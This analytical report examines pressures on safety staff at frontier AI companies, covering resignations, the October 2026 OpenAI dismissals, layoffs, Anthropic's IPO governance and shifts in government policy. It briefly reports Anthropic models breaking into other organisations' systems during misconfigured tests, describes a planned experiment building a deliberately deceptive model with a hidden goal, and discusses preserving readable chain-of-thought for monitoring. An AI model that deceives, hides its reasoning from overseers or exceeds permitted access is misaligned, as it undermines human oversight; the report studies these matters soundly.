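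Launch deadlines probably put similar pressure on those staff. Their results may be even harder to measure, because prevented catastrophes can't be observed. However, frontier safety frameworks require tests before release, while only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described any compulsory review.

### Public testimony, 2024 to 2026

What outsiders know about catastrophic-risk staff comes mostly from public statements, which mix things the speakers saw with conclusions they drew.

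When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had led the superalignment team, so he knew first-hand that it had struggled to get computing power. He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He probably knew less about safety work elsewhere in the company, such as the safeguards on ChatGPT, so he was partly inferring when he judged the whole company's culture.

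Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had reportedly dismissed. The superalignment team had announced a programme of research grants in December 2023. The announcement credited ten people, not counting administrative and communications staff, and three of them were still at OpenAI five months later.

Daniel Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI in April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He also said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. In May, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

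In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too weak because they mainly cover illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The letter is good evidence that staff felt unable to speak freely, but it contains little about what any safety team had found.

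*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation. He gave no example, so outsiders can't tell whether he meant a dangerous release or an ordinary compromise. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI when it began testing adverts in ChatGPT. Her main warning was that adverts would tempt the company to exploit what users had confided.

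Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people. His post was viewed more than 115 million times, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had not worked on safety. He had moved to Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report based on the Wall Street Journal.

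Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This is the race model's argument, and his resignation adds no new evidence for it.

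He did have first-hand evidence about what his colleagues believed. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish article that reproduces his posts, includes his claim that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit their fears in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while those at Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. His comparison is useful because few people have worked at both companies, although he had spent only four months at Anthropic.

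In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply is stronger evidence than the resignation, because he works on the problem and was criticising his own employer.

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models in his three and a half years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his charge that OpenAI, rushing from one launch to the next, "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

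Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He had watched the launches himself, and some of the failures were public by then. His claim that the company's culture caused the failures is an informed judgement.

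OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days before the essay appeared, after the model did badly in alignment tests. The cancellation shows that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI, but a single case doesn't refute Robinson's complaint about the company's usual pace. Voice of Sikkim reports that Robinson had hired a public relations firm. That may help explain the attention his essay got, but it has little bearing on whether he was right.

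### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak were known for their work on the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. They were lead authors of a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve this text because people can read it to catch a misbehaving model. In 2026 they warned colleagues about new designs that would do more of the reasoning where nobody could read it.

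*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of the dismissals. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

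The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. The table combines what they told the Journal, as reported by Hindustan Times, with their posts quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he took out company secrets first |
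| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. In it they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

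OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Their statement, printed in The Indian Express, refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denies that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, KJZZ reports. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal especially unclear.

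Outsiders can't check the most important claims. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, and the researchers say they received no written explanation. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The disappearing messages might have cleared or incriminated the researchers.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext, because OpenAI gave the three researchers different, weak reasons at simultaneous meetings. The Journal's later report makes this less clear. A single leak investigation would explain the shared timing, and could have found a different violation by each person. It could also have given managers an excuse to remove people they found troublesome. Balesni said part of him hoped for a duller explanation, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety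 researchers over Signal chats* reports.

OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that both had worked on superalignment. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz argues that this history makes it reasonable to distrust OpenAI's version of events.

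Five dismissals of current or former safety researchers look like a pattern, but we can't be sure without knowing how many other employees OpenAI has dismissed over leaks. News outlets seldom report the dismissal of an engineer with no public profile.

Other OpenAI employees may have become more cautious. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be understandable, since OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three did wrong. Their letter asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

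The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't pull back; METR was one of the four outside groups that signed agreements with the company in November. It is much harder to test Wang's fear that employees won't dare tell these assessors what is going on.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in protest are probably more worried than those who stay, so resignations alone don't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. Suppose ten of a team's 100 members think their employer is reckless, and five of them resign and say so while everyone else keeps quiet. The public hears only from critics, although 90% of the team disagrees with them. The public would hear the same thing if 60 members shared the critics' view and only five spoke.

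Worried employees may keep quiet because they have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. Many also own shares that public criticism could make less valuable. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there vested, or became his to keep. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This makes it implausible that his warning was publicity for Anthropic, though the warning could still be wrong. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

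Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably kept their shares. If employees often wait for their equity before speaking out, their complaints may describe conditions from a year or more earlier.

Staff who speak publicly have their own interests. Leike joined a competitor in the same month he criticised OpenAI. The three dismissed researchers want to clear their names, while OpenAI wants to defend its decision and keep the trust of its remaining staff. Employees who stay have a reason to believe their work does more good than harm. The most credible statements are those that don't help the speaker's case, such as Coxon's admission that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety.

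### Employees as a cause

Employees can also change what companies do. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who coined this use of the word "pacing", later put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000.

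Only 13 people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. Worry had probably spread, but the new letter was also easier to sign. Its signatories asked governments to slow the whole industry, so employees could support it without accusing their own employer. Because most signatories presumably still had their jobs, the letter shows that concern about the pace of AI wasn't confined to people who had left.

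In September, within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a coordinated slowdown shortly before Coxon resigned, according to RMF24. The timing is consistent with pressure from employees, but the attack on Hugging Face could also have alarmed executives and staff alike. Amodei named the attack as one of his reasons, and Hindustan Times reports that METR's findings about it had shaken Coxon days before he resigned. To separate the two causes, we would need to find a company whose staff stayed quiet after the attack and see how its leaders responded.

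Wiblin argues that employee pressure works partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear losing staff and recruits who come to see them as "the bad guys". His recent example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. He objected that it would make it very hard for the government to stop dangerous training, and would prevent states from requiring safety plans or independent evaluations. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, though Wiblin thought the changes were too small. Much of the criticism came from outsiders, so the episode shows that Anthropic responds to pressure, but not how much of that pressure came from staff.

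Coxon's career better illustrates the recruitment argument. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it hire him, a pretraining researcher, from its main rival, and he left once he decided Anthropic was racing too. A company's reputation for safety can therefore affect its ability to hire the people who make its models more capable, as well as safety specialists.

But staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring him back, according to Transformer. Altman returned within days, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign. This is the clearest case of employees changing a frontier AI company's course, and it probably reduced the influence of people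 worried about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave, and the company could hardly have continued without them. A letter signed by a tenth of the staff was a much weaker threat, and OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers less than three months later. The threat may weaken further as AI does more of the technical work, because a company that needs fewer researchers to build its next model has less to lose when some of them object.

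## Before and after changes in the market

Critics often trace a safety team's decline to a market event, such as a share sale or a rival's launch. These events have specific dates, unlike employees' worries, which build up gradually, so comparing the team before and after the event can test whether the critics are right.

### What a fair comparison needs

The method looks for a cause by measuring the same thing on either side of a dated event. It works best with a second company that the event didn't touch, because that company shows what would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a company gives 6% of its research computing power to safety before it sells shares to the public, and 4% a year later. If a similar company that stayed private went from 5% to 4% over the same year, the sale probably explains only half of the first company's fall:

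(4 − 6) − (4 − 5) = −1 percentage point

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two companies would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is more believable if they had been changing by similar amounts before it.

Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so an event at one soon affects the others, which makes it hard to find an unaffected company for comparison. Companies also act before the date that outsiders choose as the dividing line. Anthropic had reportedly hired a law firm by December 2025 to prepare for a possible listing (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025), almost a year before its shares began trading. It weakened its promise to pause in February 2026. Nobody has shown that the planned listing was the reason, but a comparison that used November 2026 as the dividing line would place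 the weaker promise in the "before" period.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut jobs when interest rates rose. A company that shrinks by half will probably lose safety staff even if its managers value safety as much as before, so a better sign of weaker commitment is that it cut a larger share of its safety staff than of its other staff.

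Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later. Twitter's machine learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had studied the site's algorithms, including a photo-cropping tool that favoured white faces. Press reports said all but one member of the team lost their jobs. If the team had between 10 and 20 people, that was a cut of 90–95%, compared with about half across the company.

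But Yoel Roth, who then ran trust and safety at Twitter, said the same layoffs cut only about 15% of his staff. Musk therefore reduced one group of safety workers much more than the company as a whole and another much less. Advertisers may explain the difference, since they care about abusive posts next to their adverts but had little reason to follow research on algorithms.

The gap later closed for trust and safety engineers. Australia's online safety regulator obtained figures showing that the company, by then called X, had cut their number from 279 to 55 by the end of May 2023. That 80% cut was almost the same as the fall in the whole workforce that Musk described to the BBC that April.

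Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, during layoffs of just under 5% of all staff. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to other groups and left about seven, five months before eliminating the team.

| Group | Cut | Whole company |
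|---|---|---|
| Twitter's machine learning ethics team, November 2022 | All but one person | About 50% |
| Twitter's trust and safety staff, November 2022 | About 15% | About 50% |
| Twitter's trust and safety engineers, October 2022 to May 2023 | 80% | About 80% |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, March 2023 | Everyone (about seven people) | Just under 5% |

Companies often save money by closing whole teams, which counts as a 100% cut to each team. A better measure for Microsoft would include everyone there who worked on responsible AI. In May 2023, Microsoft put that number at nearly 350 people, just over a third of them full time. The final cut of seven people was about 2% of the 350 and between 5% and 6% of the full-time group, roughly in line with cuts in the rest of the company.

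That estimate has a large gap because Microsoft didn't publish a comparable total for 2022, and other responsible AI staff may also have lost their jobs. Twitter's figures don't show how its other small research teams fared, and the company changed owner in the same fortnight, so we can't separate the effect of the layoffs from the effect of Musk's takeover. Apple would be a natural comparison because it avoided mass layoffs in those years, but it doesn't publish how many people work on responsible AI.

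Microsoft shrank its ethics and society team in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. An executive told the staff at the time that the pressure to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very, very high", according to a recording that Platformer obtained. Competition probably contributed to the team's decline, but Microsoft planned to start that competition itself.

### The race after ChatGPT

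OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that December that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and Microsoft put one of OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Anthropic had finished a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, when the race was under way and it had less to gain by waiting.

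Tougher competition does not appear to have shrunk safety teams immediately in the year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI announced its superalignment team seven months after the release and its preparedness team four months after that. Anthropic published its first frontier safety framework, and the heads of three frontier companies signed the statement on extinction.

In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an Anthropic safety project in which Evan Hubinger wanted to build a version of Claude that would deceive its users. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden one, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He would then apply the usual training with human feedback and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder leading the meeting, warned him not to assume that it would. Anthropic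 argues that a company can't lead on safety without building advanced models, partly because projects like this need a capable model. If so, the race to build such models can increase both safety research and danger.

Several other things changed during those months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much more capable than the model behind ChatGPT and may have frightened researchers regardless of what competitors were doing. Governments began asking companies for promises. OpenAI also had far more money and grew from about 375 employees in January to about 770 in November.

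The answer also depends on when the "after" period ends. By December 2023, OpenAI had gained two safety teams since ChatGPT's launch, but by May 2024 the better known of them had closed. ChatGPT affected every frontier company, so there is no obvious comparison that would settle the matter. The record is evidence against the simplest claim, that competition makes companies cut safety staff immediately. It fits better with a narrower prediction of the race model, that competition threatens the safety work that delays a release.

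### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups had days to test new models for dangerous capabilities, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that month. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

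OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can speed up tests that consist of thousands of fixed questions, which a computer can ask overnight. But fitting six months of testing into a week would mean working 26 times as fast, and some of the work depends on people having ideas. If a tester needs eight weeks to find a new way to misuse a model, running the standard questions faster won't reveal it in the first week. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote in its report on o3 that it had carried out its evaluation in a relatively short time. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate this, since the admission made its own work look weaker.

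The comparison still has weaknesses. GPT-4 may have had unusually long testing, so using it as the baseline could make any later model look rushed. No single event explains the shorter testing, either. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week that spring, so the shortening began well before 2025. OpenAI said at the time that it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

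Even with those doubts, the reports of shorter tests are better evidence of commercial pressure than the closure of any one team. Competition leaves companies less time, and both the newspaper's sources and an outside tester said they had less time for testing. The reports don't show how many dangers the shorter tests missed, if any.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement. It published the prospectus in October and sold about 980 million shares in November at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set a week earlier, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several chipmakers and other technology companies invested another $26 billion privately.

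Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). American offerings have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, according to figures kept by Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, so the rise doesn't show what investors think of the company's commitment to safety.

Buyers of those shares got very little power. The seven co-founders together hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mint (2026), reprinting a Barron's article, reports that four of the seven can decide ordinary questions, and that each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of their stock and still have a say in how that share votes. A founder with $20 billion of stock could sell all but about $400 million of it and keep that say.

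Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. This majority is weaker than it looks because one of the seats has extra approval requirements, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. The trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to Head Topics' summary of an Associated Press story, *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026).

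The changes are easiest to see by comparison with the arrangement a few weeks earlier. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reconstructs that arrangement from the company's certificate of incorporation.

| Who chooses the seven directors | October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Four, one seat vacant | Three, and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
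| Founders, through their votes | Two, elected by common shareholders | Three, in effect |
| Outside investors | One | None of their own |

Anthropic's listing reduced outside investors' formal power over the board, which is the opposite of what many people expect when a company goes public. Those investors lost their director, and the founders gained power. In a dispute over safety, the trust and the founders could each count on three directors they had chosen, and the seventh would be someone both had accepted.

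The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, and it doesn't normally approve releases. Sharma reports that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other companies' systems already create much the same danger, both the board and the trust must approve. This gives the trust a formal say in the situation the race model describes, where a company justifies its own risk by pointing to its rivals.

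NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders can also dissolve the trust, but only if all seven of them and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model. Mowshowitz, who calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", doubts that it would resist much over extinction anyway.

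Outside shareholders will struggle to defend the trust. Sharma reports that an investor or group can sue over the trust's agreement only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keeps them throughout the case. At the offer price, that stake could be worth around $100 billion.

According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders' control could end if fewer than three of them remain in their voting company for 90 consecutive days. That would start a 450-day transition, after which their special share would disappear. The trust would then have much more influence, which could matter if the founders retire before anyone solves the hard safety problems.

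### Will public investors squeeze safety?

One reason to worry about safety commitments is that companies may miss their targets. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* argued in June that if OpenAI releases a better model first, analysts may decide that Anthropic is too cautious. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands might cloud decisions such as whether to hold back a risky model.

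Investors can influence even founders who hold voting control, and the resulting cuts can shrink safety teams that nobody mentioned. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging Meta to cut its payroll costs by 20%. Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes and could have ignored it, but Meta's share price had collapsed, and two weeks later he dismissed 11,000 people, or 13% of staff. Further layoffs the next year severely reduced the responsible AI team.

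Anthropic's staff could pass on the same pressure. NPR puts their combined equity at about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. A delay that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and founders must wait up to a year. They therefore have a strong interest in the share price through much of 2027.

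A private company can face such pressure too. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with equity pushed for his return. OpenAI had no public shareholders, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. Anthropic's investors spent that weekend asking the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he assured them it couldn't. Protecting a chief executive from sudden removal reassures investors, but it also removes one way of stopping him.

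The case for the listing rests partly on the company's legal form as a public benefit corporation. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Twitter as a contrasting example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors had a duty to sell, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public interest against such an offer. If Twitter had been one, its ethics team might not have come under Musk's ownership.

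Disclosure may also help. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's month-long training delay from its prospectus, and a listed company must keep reporting facts that matter to investors. Anthropic also warned buyers of its shares that it might give up business for the public's benefit, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that a delay deceived them.

Money is another protection. Sharma suggests that boards ask how a 90-day delay would affect the company's finances. For Anthropic, figures reported by The Tech Portal allow a rough answer. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion (revenue of $16.96 billion plus an operating loss of $567 million). Before the share sale, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover more than seven such quarters with no revenue. A delayed launch wouldn't stop revenue from existing models, so Anthropic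 can easily afford to wait three months.

If growth slowed for several years, Anthropic's contracts would put pressure on it to keep releasing better models, even if every shareholder were patient. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for much of that capacity whether or not customers use it. Anthropic signed many of these contracts while it was private.

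So far, there is almost no evidence from after Anthropic's listing. By December 2026, the company had been listed for only a few weeks and had not published results for a full quarter as a public company. The training delay happened before the share sale. Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure came on the first day of trading, when making it required no sacrifice.

On the same day, Amodei compared faster AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and can now go at 200. He told CNBC that pacing meant driving at perhaps 90 and using the rest to build the model properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). By that analogy, a company that is pacing itself still moves 50% faster than before. The article also reports METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly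 as a year earlier.

A proper test is now possible because Anthropic has published one figure from before its IPO. In July 2026, about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. If Anthropic repeats the measurement in July 2027 with the same definitions, outsiders will be able to compare the figures from before and after the IPO. OpenAI could serve as the comparison because it now plans to list in 2027, Stan reports, although in June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected its prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic set its price. The comparison would be imperfect, since OpenAI described its cuts in the summer of 2026 as streamlining for its own IPO. OpenAI would also have to publish the same figure.

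Most of what weakened safety work at xAI was already happening before its parent company, SpaceX, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Three of xAI's few safety staff had announced their departures by January. xAI's grade in the AI Safety Index fell from a D to an F the month after the sale, but the index's researchers were still collecting evidence in June, so the timing can easily mislead.

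### Selling safety to businesses

Competition would protect safety work if customers paid for it, and Amodei says they do. According to Semafor, he told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster.

He is probably right about much of what businesses want. A bank doesn't want a chatbot that invents loan terms or leaks account details, and research on making models follow instructions helps with both. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed 600 American business technology buyers in 2024. As a reason for switching models, 46% named security and safety, 44% named price and 42% named performance. But "security and safety" includes ordinary data protection, and probably few of those buyers were thinking about risks such as engineered pandemics.

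Anthropic's sales are consistent with Amodei's account but don't prove it. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express, but many of them may have just wanted the best programming assistant. Head Topics' *Anthropic's Record-Breaking IPO Highlights the AI Giant's Worst Enemy—Itself* reports that sales kept growing after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Refusing the Pentagon's demands therefore didn't visibly drive away other customers.

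The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of how customers respond to bad safety news. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Its revenue grew by 47% from July to September, down from about 143% the quarter before (calculated from totals in The Tech Portal). Mowshowitz gives reasons for the slowdown other than the disclosure: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and one Anthropic model had problems with how it handled stored data. If he is right, customers reacted mainly to quality and to the risk to their own data.

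Some safety work also loses customers directly. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, and it estimates that 5–7% of that ($1.7–2.3 billion) came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It expects the proportion to fall as enforcement improves. A listed company that enforces its rules faster will, at least at first, report lower sales than one that ignores violations.

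A cautious company also can't easily keep its customers while it catches up. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, and about 48% came through online marketplaces run by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. A customer who finds Claude too slow or too strict can often switch models without changing supplier.

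Economists could eventually use share prices to infer what investors think of safety. In an event study, they estimate how much a share would have moved on a given day, based on its usual relationship with the market, and subtract that from its actual movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it falls 5% on a day when the market falls 1%, the news probably lowered its price by about 4%. This method needs months of earlier trading data, which Anthropic doesn't have, and OpenAI has no public share price. No published event study appears to have measured how investors respond to safety news from either company.

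Studies of other industries have had mixed results. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders lost far more from drug and car recalls in the United States than the recalls directly cost, and that competitors' shares also fell. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls and found little effect. The competitors' losses in the first study are consistent with Anthropic's warning about accidents at rival companies. If AI accidents had the same effect, each company would have less to gain from being more careful than its rivals.

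Investors can punish an AI company for an embarrassing mistake. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% on 8 February 2023, after an advert for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error about a telescope. But many of those investors feared that the company was falling behind Microsoft, so the fall may have pushed Google to move faster.

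## Before and after changes in government and the accidents of 2026

A new government changes the incentives of every frontier AI company in the country on the same day, whereas a share sale mostly changes those of one company. There is therefore no unaffected competitor for comparison, but one advantage is that the companies don't choose the date.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In 2023 governments gave companies credit for taking catastrophic risk seriously. Executives went to the White House that July to announce their voluntary commitments. On 30 October Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain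 and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models.

Several companies responded by publishing their safety policies just before the summit, because the British government had asked them to, and at least one formed a new team. OpenAI announced its preparedness team on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. The summit probably influenced the timing of the announcement more than the decision to form the team, since OpenAI had announced its superalignment team in July without a summit to prompt it.

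Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a follow-up summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Wired reported in March that the American institute had removed "AI safety" from the skills it expected of outside research partners. In June the US government renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

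| | What companies changed in 2025 | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Words | OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws; Anthropic took down a web page about its promises to Biden | Anthropic still warned the government about biological weapons |
| Pledges | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance; OpenAI let itself relax its safeguards if a rival did | Google and Meta published or updated frontier safety frameworks; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice |
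| Staff | OpenAI left its head of preparedness post empty for about ten months | No frontier company is known to have closed a catastrophic-risk team in the first half of the year |

Anthropic said it still stood by the promises on the missing page, so that change may have been only administrative. Google's change was more serious. In 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google had ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped both limits two weeks after Trump's inauguration, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

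The new frameworks are weaker evidence of firm commitment than they look, because companies had promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish them by the Paris summit and would have been embarrassed not to. Companies signed the European code, which suggests that they were also considering policy outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic kept letting the two renamed institutes test their models, though neither government was threatening to pass a law if they stopped.

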